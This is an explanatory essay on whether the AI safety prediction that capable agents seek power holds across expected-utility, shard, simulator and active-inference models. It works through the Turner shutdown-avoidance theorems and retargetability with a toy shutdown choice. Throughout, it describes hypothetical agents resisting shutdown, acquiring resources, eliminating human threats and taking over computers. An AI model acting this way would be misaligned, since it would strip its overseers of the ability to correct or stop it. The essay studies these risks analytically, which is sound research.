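# Whether power-seeking predictions survive across expected-utility, shard, simulator and active-inference models of AI agents

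## What is the power-seeking prediction, and what would it take for it to survive a change of model?

The power-seeking prediction is a claim from AI safety that capable AI agents will tend to gain and keep power, largely regardless of their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. An agent, loosely, is any system that chooses actions with a view to their results. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It includes money, computing hardware, influence over people, and staying switched on, since an agent that is off can achieve very little.

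Researchers derived the prediction for an idealized agent that assigns a number to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest number on average. Engineers train modern neural networks on text, games or feedback instead of writing in those numbers, and researchers disagree about how to describe the result. Some describe a trained network as a bundle of values that switch on and off with the context, some as a predictor that produces characters, and some in terms from the neuroscience of perception. The prediction might hold under all of these descriptions, or it might follow only from the idealized one.

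### Where the prediction comes from

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which he describes in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk. The robot can't play any more games if someone turns it off or destroys it, so it ranks any action that lets this happen very low and will act strongly to prevent it. It will also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Nobody has to program in a survival instinct or a desire for property, because both follow from the goal of playing chess.

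Omohundro meant this to hold for every design, whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because he thought they all face the same pressures. His reason comes from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids every such trap must act as if it maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for these weaknesses and remove them when that didn't take too many resources, and so would gradually become more like the economist's rational agent. On this view, other kinds of agent are earlier stages of that rational agent,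 so a change of model doesn't change the prediction in the long run.

Later writers still quote the version of the idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many different final goals and situations. He infers that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" and lists five: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

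Bostrom's version assumes less than Omohundro's. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and an agent with that skill will tend to notice what would help it, even if it never becomes a textbook utility maximizer. Bostrom was unenthusiastic about the kind of argument Omohundro relied on. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose probabilities are incoherent, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that does not bet, loses little by staying incoherent and saves the effort of correcting its probabilities. That point concerns beliefs, whereas the problem for Omohundro's circular traveller is preferences, but a similar reply seems available there too. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet we would not normally say they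 have a drive to do it.

The prediction matters for AI risk because, if true, it means that goals that seem harmless could be dangerous. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A very capable system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. Humans might be such threats, and Bostrom noted that they are also physical resources.

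The same idea carries weight in the longer arguments that people now give for existential risk from AI. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes one of these apart, a version due to Joe Carlsmith. It has six steps, all dated to before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
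3. Building aligned agents, roughly ones with the goals people would want them to have, proves much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole is disempowered.
6. That is an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad reads the argument as using convergence to support two steps. The claim that power is valuable for many different goals supports the step about seeking power, and the claim that useful goals for which power is *not* valuable are hard to find supports the step about alignment being hard. He thinks the leading defences of convergence do not establish it in a form strong enough to support either step.

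### Three claims inside one prediction

Bostrom's definition fits into a single sentence, but there is an inference in the middle of it. It starts with what would help an agent and ends with what agents will do. Thorstad separates the two halves, and then adds a stronger claim that the risk argument needs. The division used from here on stays close to his:

- The *usefulness claim*: more power would help an agent with most of the goals it might have.
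- The *pursuit claim*: an agent that can keep or gain power at a given choice tends to do so.
- The *generality claim*: the agent does so across contexts, and on a scale that would displace human control.

The generality claim adds "across contexts" to Thorstad's strongest claim, which concerns only how much power agents would seek. The addition matters because some models of AI agents allow for a system that seeks power in one kind of situation but not in others.

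Thorstad's attitude to money shows that some of the three claims can be true of a person while others are false. Money would help with many of his goals, so the usefulness claim is true of him. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The pursuit claim therefore fails for that choice. It holds when he does an ordinary month's work for his salary, which he does hope to get. He does not seek control of the world, however, so the generality claim fails. Most people do not seek it either, and Thorstad doubts that this is only because they expect to fail. Most of them find the prospect unappealing.

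Writers on AI risk often state only the usefulness claim, that some subgoals are useful for many final goals, and call it instrumental convergence. Thorstad quotes definitions of this kind from Adam Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Bales. None of these definitions includes a claim about what agents will in fact pursue, so a reader can accept them without accepting any prediction of behaviour.

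The human example shows only that the inference from usefulness to pursuit is not valid as it stands. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values that outweigh the money. An agent with only one goal has no other values to weigh against power, so for that agent usefulness comes close to implying pursuit. The remaining consideration is whether getting the power would hurt its goal more than having the power would help.

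The predicted scale of power-seeking can also depend on the model of the agent. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximizer could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, each time for a smaller gain in certainty. As long as no other action had higher expected utility, it would never stop checking, and it would keep acquiring resources for the checks. A very modest goal would then lead to unlimited acquisition. But Bostrom's case is explicitly about an expected-utility maximizer, and a person who wanted 32 paperclips would stop after counting them once or twice.

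So the gap between the claims depends on how an agent's goals are put together and how they produce its choices, and the competing models of AI agents differ on both.

### Four models of an agent

In the expected-utility model, an agent has a probability for each outcome of each action and a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how much it prefers that outcome. It takes the action *a* with the highest value of

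EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. The model comes from the economics of the 1940s, where von Neumann and others used it to describe a rational chooser. It does not require that anyone find the numbers written down inside the agent, only that the agent act as if they were there. This is the setting in which Alexander Turner and colleagues later turned the prediction into theorems.

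Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, replaces the single utility function with many partial influences called shards. Each shard is learned and affects decisions in some contexts but not others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates how one forms. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely to shape later decisions in similar settings. As the title suggests, Pope and Turner meant the theory first for humans, but its supporters also apply it to neural networks trained with rewards.

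Simulator theory is about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. It became known through a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus. The theory treats the trained network as a simulator, something like a rule for how text continues, and distinguishes it from the characters that appear in the text. The same network can produce a ruthless general or a shy librarian, depending on the opening it is given. Each of these is a persona, a character with traits and apparent goals that the network produces in a given context. "The agent" could therefore mean the network or the persona, and the power-seeking prediction might hold for one but not the other.

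Active inference comes from neuroscience, mainly from Karl Friston's work, and was first applied to brains and living organisms. An active-inference agent has an internal model of what causes its observations, and it prefers some observations to others. An animal, for example, prefers those that go with being warm and fed. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a quantity that is higher when the plan's expected results are further from the preferred observations and when the plan would leave more uncertainty. It may therefore act only to gain information, whereas an expected-utility agent values information for its own sake only if its utility function says so explicitly.

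Economists, neuroscientists, students of human motivation and people trying to understand language models thus built these models while studying different things, but each model now has advocates who use it to describe AI systems. The models can also overlap. A defender of Omohundro could say that any shard agent careful enough to avoid exploitation would also act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

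### How to compare models that are all partly false

None of the four models is likely to describe any AI system exactly. Biologists have long faced the same problem, and they address it with a method that philosophers call robustness analysis.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations that nobody could solve. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they cannot tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that a result is robust if these models still lead to similar conclusions.

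One of his examples was the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He derived it from three models. The first had two sharply different environments, and the second had a continuous range of them. He left genetics out of both and looked only for the optimal population, so he gave the third an explicit, very simple genetic system.

Levins also gives an example of a result that only appeared robust. In the standard equation for population growth, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*, *x* is the size of the population, *r* its intrinsic rate of increase and *K* the number the environment can support. From this one can derive that a high *r* leads to a smaller average population, and another researcher got the same result from a model of many predators and prey that has no *K*. Levins found that the models agreed because in both of them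 a high *r* also speeds up the crash when a population overshoots, which nobody had intended *r* to mean. Adding a term −*px* for outside predation to the simple equation reverses the result, because the population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*. Two models of AI agents could likewise agree on a prediction because they share an unintended feature.

The wider habit is older than population biology. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traced the use of several means to "triangulate" on one result back to Aristotle. The most explicit procedure is the one that Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, drew from models of predators and prey. In the simplest of these, the prey population *V* and the predator population *P* change according to

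d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*
d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*,

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators, *a* the rate of capture and *b* the rate at which captured prey become new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*), so there are *rb*/*m* predators for every prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. The ratio falls, and spraying shifts the balance toward the prey, which in a farmer's field may well be the pest.

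The simple model also predicts that both populations oscillate forever. If we add a limit on how many prey the land can feed, the endless oscillation disappears but the pesticide result remains. The pesticide result also remains if we add a limit on how much predators can eat. So, unlike the endless oscillation, it doesn't depend on these simplifications.

Weisberg's procedure starts with finding the result that the models share. The modeller then looks for the common structure that produces it. In the predator-prey models, the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Next, the modeller states that, other things being equal, the result follows wherever this structure is present. The modeller must then say what the mathematics represents in the world and find out which disturbances break the link between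 the structure and the result.

To use the conditional to predict anything about a particular lake or forest, one must also show that the real system has the structure and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg was clear that the analysis does not confirm its own results, partly in reply to critics who had accused Levins of trying to learn about nature without observing it. He also conceded that when models come from different mathematical frameworks, theorists may have to judge by experience whether two structures are the same. This concession is important here because the four models of AI agents come from different frameworks.

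Even if all four models yielded an agent that seeks power, the method would still require us to know which feature of each model was responsible, whether it was the same feature in all four, and whether the AI systems that companies build have it.

### The shutdown choice

Comparing the models requires a problem simple enough to work through in each one. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces Omohundro's argument to a chess player that should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. The shutdown choice keeps the off switch but doesn't assume that the agent's goal is to play chess.

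An AI agent is running, and its operator asks it to shut down. The agent can do one of two things:

- *Accept*. The agent shuts down, and the outcome is O.
- *Continue*. The agent stays on, and at the next step it can bring about any one of three outcomes, A, B or C.

For example, an agent might look after a company's files. In outcome O, the agent is off and the files are unchanged. In A, the files have been moved to a new server; in B, they have been fully backed up; and in C, the old copies have been deleted. The details could be different, as long as the four outcomes are lasting and mutually exclusive, continuing is possible and has no drawback in itself, and the agent has correct information about where each option leads. The set-up doesn't specify which outcome the agent prefers, or assume that "prefers" is the right word for what goes on inside it.

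Continuing keeps power in the sense defined at the start, because an agent that stays on can still reach any of three results, A, B or C, while an agent that accepts shutdown can reach only O. This way of counting is open to dispute, since someone could divide O into a hundred slightly different ways of being off, or group A, B and C together as "carrying on working".

For each model, we ask what the agent does and why. The usefulness claim is about how many of the agent's possible goals would be better served if it stayed on. The pursuit claim is about whether it does stay on. A single choice cannot settle the generality claim, so we also have to vary the story by changing the operator or the task, or by supposing that staying on means locking the operator out of the building.

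The "why" is there because of Levins's growth equation. One agent might continue because it compared the four outcomes and did not rank O highest. Another might continue because it has learned to finish its current job, and a third because the character it is playing would refuse. All three would look the same to an observer, but an operator who wants the next agent to accept would have to change something different in each case.

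## Why do most goals make it optimal for an ideal agent to keep its options open?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that power helps with almost any goal, but neither counted the goals. Critics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, doubted that machines would want power unless people had given them human-like instincts. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that has no instincts and always does what is best for its goal, and counts the goals for which the best action keeps more options open. In environments with a certain kind of symmetry, there are at least as many of these goals as there are goals for which giving up options is best. In the shutdown choice, there are three times as many.

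### States, rewards and options

The count uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of world states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. Turner and colleagues keep the reward function separate from the environment so that they can vary the goal while holding the environment fixed.

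The shutdown choice has six states in this model. The agent begins in Start, where it receives the operator's request. The action Accept leads to O. The action Continue leads to Running, from which three further actions lead to A, B and C. The four outcomes are terminal states, meaning the agent stays in whichever one it reaches.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Which policy is best depends on the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full size, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. Whatever state the agent starts in, an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. An agent that follows such a policy is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is that total. At γ = 1 the total can grow without limit, so Turner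 and colleagues compare the average reward per step instead. An agent that maximizes this average is completely patient, and rewards in states it only passes through don't affect the average.

We can compare the options without mentioning any goal by using visit distributions. The visit distribution of a policy lists how often the agent will be in each state, with a visit *t* steps away counting for γᵗ. If the agent accepts shutdown, the list has 1 for Start, γ/(1 − γ) for O (the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + ...), and 0 for everything else. If it continues and goes to A, the list has 1 for Start, γ for Running, γ²/(1 − γ) for A, and 0 for everything else. The value of a policy is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there. Start has four of them and O has one.

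Some entries in such an inventory are useless. An agent that can stay in either of two rooms could also walk back and forth between them forever, but no goal makes this strictly better than staying in the better room. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can leave them out of their theorems.

### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues turned power, in the sense of the ability to achieve a range of goals, into a formula. They write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

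POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward of state *s*, and *V*(*s*, γ) is the best value the agent can obtain from *s* if its reward function is *R*. E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does, so the reward does not indicate control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

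Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in O can only stay in O, so the expression in the brackets is *R*(O) × γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front reduces this to *R*(O), which averages 1/2. An agent in Running can pick the best of A, B and C, so its POWER is the average of the largest of three random numbers. The chance that all three fall below *x* is *x*³, so the average of the largest is 3/4. For *n* options, it is *n*/(*n* + 1). The agent's POWER is therefore 1/2 after accepting shutdown and 3/4 after continuing, at every discount rate above 0.

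POWER is an observer's measure. The agent does not calculate it or try to increase it, and Turner and colleagues take care to show that optimal agents do not seek it by definition. (A rival measure, empowerment, comes from information theory and matters for active inference.)

### What "most goals" means

These numbers depend on the distribution we draw rewards from. If we know that the agent's reward is 1 in O and 0 everywhere else, we can be sure that it will accept shutdown, and O has the highest possible POWER when we average over that one reward function. So any statement about what agents "tend" to do can seem to just repeat our prior beliefs about their goals.

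Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each reward function with its own permutations. A permutation keeps the list of rewards but changes which states get them. A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions that can be produced this way. The function with 1 in O and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of six, because the 1 can go in any of the six states. For a patient agent, accepting is better under one of the six (1 in O), and continuing is better under three (1 in A, B or C). Neither is better under the other two (1 in Start or Running), because all four lasting outcomes are worth 0.

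The definition of "most" is a count of this kind. Let *f*(*R*) and *g*(*R*) be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the best values obtainable by continuing and by accepting. Then *f* is at least as large as *g* for most reward functions if, for every reward function *R*,

(number of *R*′ in the orbit of *R* with *f*(*R*′) > *g*(*R*′)) ≥ (number of *R*′ in the orbit of *R* with *f*(*R*′) < *g*(*R*′)).

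This condition is demanding because it has to hold in every orbit, including the orbit of an unusually harmless reward function. The same definition works if we are unsure about the agent's goal and have a probability distribution over reward functions, except that we permute the distribution instead. However, "most" is weaker than it sounds, because an exact tie satisfies it.

### Why the larger branch wins

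The shutdown choice illustrates the one observation that the proof relies on. Accepting leads to one lasting outcome, and continuing leads to a choice of three. If we swap the labels O and A, the outcome of accepting becomes one of the three outcomes of continuing. The paper describes this as the larger branch containing a copy of the smaller one.

If a reward function makes accepting strictly best for a patient agent, it must give O a higher reward than A, B or C. Swapping the rewards of O and A puts the highest of the four rewards in A, so the new reward function makes continuing strictly best. Every reward function that favours accepting therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours continuing. Two different functions never share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original function. So the functions that favour accepting cannot outnumber those that favour continuing,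 whatever the reward values are.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. If a reward function makes B the best outcome, swapping O and A leaves B the best, and the agent still continues. Reward functions like this create the imbalance.

The shutdown choice has three such swaps, because we can exchange O with A, B or C. Each function that favours accepting therefore has three distinct partners, each with a different best outcome. So in every orbit with a function that favours accepting, at least three times as many functions favour continuing. For the general case, Turner and colleagues prove only "at least as many". They expect the tendency to be stronger in more complex environments, but they leave open whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

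### From permutations to avoiding shutdown

Their Proposition 6.9 applies the idea at every discount rate. Suppose two actions, *a* and *b*, are available in the same state, and the visit distributions available after *a* contain a copy of those available after *b*, made by swapping pairs of states and leaving the rest unchanged. Then for most reward functions, *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *b* and leads to at least as much POWER. The claim about POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the original state after taking *b*. The claim about optimality requires that the agent has no third way of reaching the states beyond *a* and *b*. If *a* also offers something further that is strictly best for some goal, the same claims do not hold with *a* and *b* swapped.

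Some consequences of this are harmless. Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase is irreversible and so removes options, and the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it.

The conditions are strict, however, and the shutdown choice as we have set it up narrowly fails to meet them. The agent reaches O after one step but A after two, so no relabelling of states turns one visit distribution into the other. If accepting shutdown led first to a state in which the agent was closing its files, and only then to O, the two sides would match step for step and the proposition would apply.

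*Theorem 6.13* avoids the problem of timing by assuming a patient agent, with γ = 1. It concerns where the agent ends up, which Turner and colleagues describe by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. For an agent that settles in A, this share is 1 for A and 0 for every other state. Suppose that one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of a second set, and that the outcomes in the two sets share no states with any other outcome that could be best for some goal. Then for most reward functions, a patient optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the first set as in the second.

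*Corollary 6.14* applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions a patient optimal agent is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in the first state. If it can also reach a third, the reverse no longer holds.

An agent that doesn't end up in a state may still pass through it. For most reward functions, a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room will end up doing something else, but it may well cross the centre on its way. An agent can never leave a terminal state, so one that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. This is why patient optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off wherever being off is a terminal state and other lasting outcomes are within reach.

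Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, the video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. They keep the game's rules but replace its score with an arbitrary reward function over the game's states. In their example, if Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and ends up at a "game over" screen that never changes. If he goes another way, he can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. For most reward functions, a patient optimal player therefore doesn't go left, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with eating pellets.

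### The shutdown choice with random goals

With independent uniform rewards, each of O, A, B and C is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent therefore accepts shutdown for a quarter of goals and continues for the rest. The uniform distribution isn't essential. Any reward function that gives the six states six different numbers has 720 permutations, and O has the highest reward of the four in exactly 180 of them.

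The agent's patience matters more. If the agent discounts the future, the reward of Running also counts, and with uniform rewards the share of goals that favour accepting is 1/2 − γ/4. At γ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and compares O with Running, so each has the higher reward for half of the goals. The share falls steadily to 1/4 as γ rises to 1.

With other rewards, the result can reverse. Suppose the six rewards are −1, −*L*, −*L*² and so on down to −*L*⁵, where *L* is enormous. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, a large enough *L* makes accepting optimal in 396 of the 720 permutations, or 55 percent. This is because continuing takes the agent through one more state, which adds a chance of reaching one of the vastly worse states. This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, because the choice doesn't meet the conditions of *Proposition 6.9* when the agent is not completely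 patient.

The agent continues because it compares four outcomes and finds that O is not the best of them. Nothing in the calculation refers to survival or power. An operator can make a patient agent accept only by giving O a higher reward than each of A, B and C. In this model, the usefulness claim also implies the pursuit claim, because an optimal policy takes the best action by definition. The only uncertainty is about which goal the agent has.

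### What Turner and colleagues did not prove

The theorems apply to finite environments in which the agent sees the whole state, and most real tasks don't meet those conditions. Irregular randomness can also prevent one branch from having an exact copy in another. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold in less tidy cases but left the proof to future work.

The assumption of optimality is further from reality. Even AI systems that outperform people at a complex task are rarely optimal, and POWER can give odd results for an agent with ordinary limits. There is a policy by which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to two easily reached outcomes. Going right leads to three, but two of those each require one exact action out of an astronomically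 large number. An agent that knew everything would have more options on the right, but one that is still learning would almost certainly not have found the two rare actions, so in practice it has more options on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

Here, "most" is measured by giving every permutation in an orbit the same weight. But engineers try to write a good reward function rather than shuffling numbers among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify. Philosophers have since objected to the equal weighting, and later work on retargetable decision procedures has relaxed the assumption of optimality.

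Optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which an agent can go to either of two states. From one it can reach three lasting outcomes, and from the other only two of the same three. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet going to the first state is optimal for only 1 goal in 3, because the other goals favour one of the two shared outcomes, and the first state is a longer route to those. This cannot happen at a fork, where the two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The shutdown choice is a fork, but gradually accumulating money or influence often isn't, because a richer agent can usually still do what a poorer one can.

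Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, but they only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else. This may be the most important limit for the debate about AI risk. The results also concern one comparison at a time. The permutations that make O less powerful than one state need not make that state less powerful than a third, and the goals that favour keeping options open at one choice need not do so at the next. The theorems therefore support a version of the pursuit claim for ideal agents but leave the generality claim open.

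### Does the answer depend on how we draw the states?

Dividing O into a hundred ways of being off does change the result. If the agent could choose among them, continuing would be best for only 3 goals in 103, and the agent's POWER after accepting would be 100/101. If chance picked one instead, accepting would be worth the average reward of the hundred, which is close to 1/2, and would be best for only about 1 goal in 8.

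A commenter who writes as ofer raised a more general objection, which Turner quotes in his blog post *MDPs are not subjective*. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the description of the state includes the blog. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, because the blog would differ. The diagram of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state in it has the same POWER.

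We can do this to the shutdown choice by adding a log of every key the agent presses, which keeps recording after the agent is off. The log doesn't change what happens to the company's files, but a switched-off agent can now still "press" A, B or C, with no effect except on the log. Both sides then have three lasting outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, and accepting shutdown is best for half of all goals.

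Turner writes that he used to accept this kind of objection but came to think it was wrong. When engineers build an agent, they decide what it observes and which actions it can take. These two encodings, together with how the world responds, determine the Markov decision process, so an onlooker is not free to redraw it. Someone who insists that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is really astronomically many different states is making a claim about the agent's encoding, which implies that we could write reward functions that distinguish all those states. That claim is false, but if it were true, optimal players would tend to run into the ghost.

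When the same essay appeared on a discussion forum as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a reader replied that this only moves the subjective choice elsewhere, because somebody still has to choose the encoding. Engineers could describe Pac-Man with just three states (the start, the ghost and living happily ever after), and then going right would no longer keep more options open. Turner answered that he wasn't claiming there is one correct encoding. To predict what an agent will do, he would take the real environment, consider the encodings its builders might use, ask which goals they would give it under each, and then apply the theorems. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

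This seems to me a good answer to the charge that the theorems can yield whatever result we like.

The prediction still depends on engineering decisions, and under some of them the tendency disappears. In the same discussion, ofer described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer closes the browser window. Nothing the customer does reduces what the chatbot can write, so every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed and concluded that optimal policies have no particular tendencies in that setting.

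But ofer still saw a danger. If the chatbot's reward were the money the customer pays, and some string of text would let it take over the customer's computer and then many others, an optimal policy would send that string or find something at least as profitable. Turner replied that this was one reward function, whereas his theorems are about most of them. The two positions are compatible because, in an unrolled tree, most reward functions depend on details of the log that no engineer would care about, and these far outnumber the ones that concern money or sales. A tendency can therefore be common among the goals people would really give an agent without showing up in a count over all permutations.

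The argument is stronger for the shutdown choice. ofer accepted that when an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, the states never form a regular tree of this kind, and POWER will generally correlate with keeping that ability. The log that evened out the two sides had to keep recording the key presses of an agent that was already off, whereas an ordinary log stops when the agent does.

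## How far does the result reach beyond ideal agents and evenly weighted goals?

The three-to-one count for the shutdown choice depends on two assumptions that no real system meets: the agent always takes the best action for its goal, and every permutation of that goal has the same weight. Later work drops the first assumption almost entirely. The second is much harder to drop, and most of the remaining disagreement is about it.

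### Agents that don't maximize

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace the ideal agent with any procedure that turns a setting into a decision. The setting, written θ, could be a utility function, the reward function in a training run, or a number on a dial. They call the procedure retargetable if rearranging the setting can move its decision from one set of outcomes to another.

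Suppose that some setting makes the agent in the shutdown choice more likely to accept than to continue. Now swap the values that the setting gives to O and A. If this always makes the agent more likely to continue, the procedure is retargetable from O to the other three outcomes. Swaps with B and C may work too. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if *n* permutations have this effect, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then in every orbit

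(number of settings that favour continuing) ≥ *n* × (number of settings that favour accepting).

The proof counts partners in the same way as the 2021 argument. It shows that several suitable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one, which Turner and colleagues had left open. With three swaps, at least three quarters of the settings in any orbit favour continuing or favour neither option.

Nothing in the proof requires the agent to maximize anything. The theorem also covers agents that

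- choose an outcome entirely at random;
- always choose the *worst* outcome by their own utility function;
- choose better outcomes more often but not always, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/*T*), where a higher *T* means a noisier agent (the Boltzmann rule);
- choose at random among all outcomes above some threshold of utility (satisficing);
- choose at random from some top fraction of the outcomes, such as the best tenth (quantilizing);
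- draw a few outcomes at random and take the best of those.

More generally, it covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

For example, suppose the four outcomes in the shutdown choice have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 finds O good enough in half of the permutations, and in those it is equally likely to accept or continue. In the other half it always continues. A Boltzmann agent with *T* = 1 favours accepting only when O has the highest utility. With *T* = 3 it doesn't favour accepting even then, because the other three outcomes together have more than half of the probability.

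Averaged over all permutations, each of these agents accepts shutdown exactly a quarter of the time. This rate depends only on how many outcomes follow shutdown and how many follow continuing, so it is the same for an agent that compares the outcomes carefully and one that picks blindly. The blind picker continues three times in four even though it has no interest in staying on.

Even the blind picker has to choose among outcomes, rather than among actions, for the result to hold. If it tossed a coin between the actions Accept and Continue, it would accept half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this distinction to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

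The theorem doesn't cover "stubborn" rules, which make the same choice whatever their setting. A system that accepted every shutdown request, however its other goals were rearranged, would be stubborn about shutdown.

The result also doesn't predict what any single system will do. One of the paper's examples is a procedure with a parameter from 1 to 6 that picks the smaller set of outcomes at 1 and the larger set at every other number. The procedure is retargetable, and five of its six settings favour the larger set. But if its owner always leaves the parameter at 1, the procedure will always pick the smaller set. To predict what a particular system will do, we would have to know how its builders choose the setting.

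### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects items. Here the procedure is a training process that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. Retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces.

At the start, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If the process is retargetable over single actions, four times as many settings favour some other action as favour "down". If going down is the only way to survive, most settings therefore lead to the player's death. A process that is retargetable over later outcomes tends to keep the player alive, because survival gives access to more of them. So most settings favour survival only if the system's goals concern outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider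 retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

Next, they reward the player for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. A player who has left the first room can reach far more screens than one who has stayed, because the score, inventory and surroundings can all differ. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes this reward leaves the room. The guaranteed ratio of reward functions that favor leaving to those that favor staying is roughly the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside.

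Real training processes do not search through every possible screen. In a more realistic version, the reward is a sum of fixed values for the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so nothing outside can influence what it learns, and changing the item values will not make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms finds a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room under some set of positive values, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping those two values makes it leave to get the sword.

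Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is good in large part because it can train agents for many different tasks. They thought agents at the time of writing already had an incentive to stay on against their designers' wishes, but posed little danger of this kind because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to do it.

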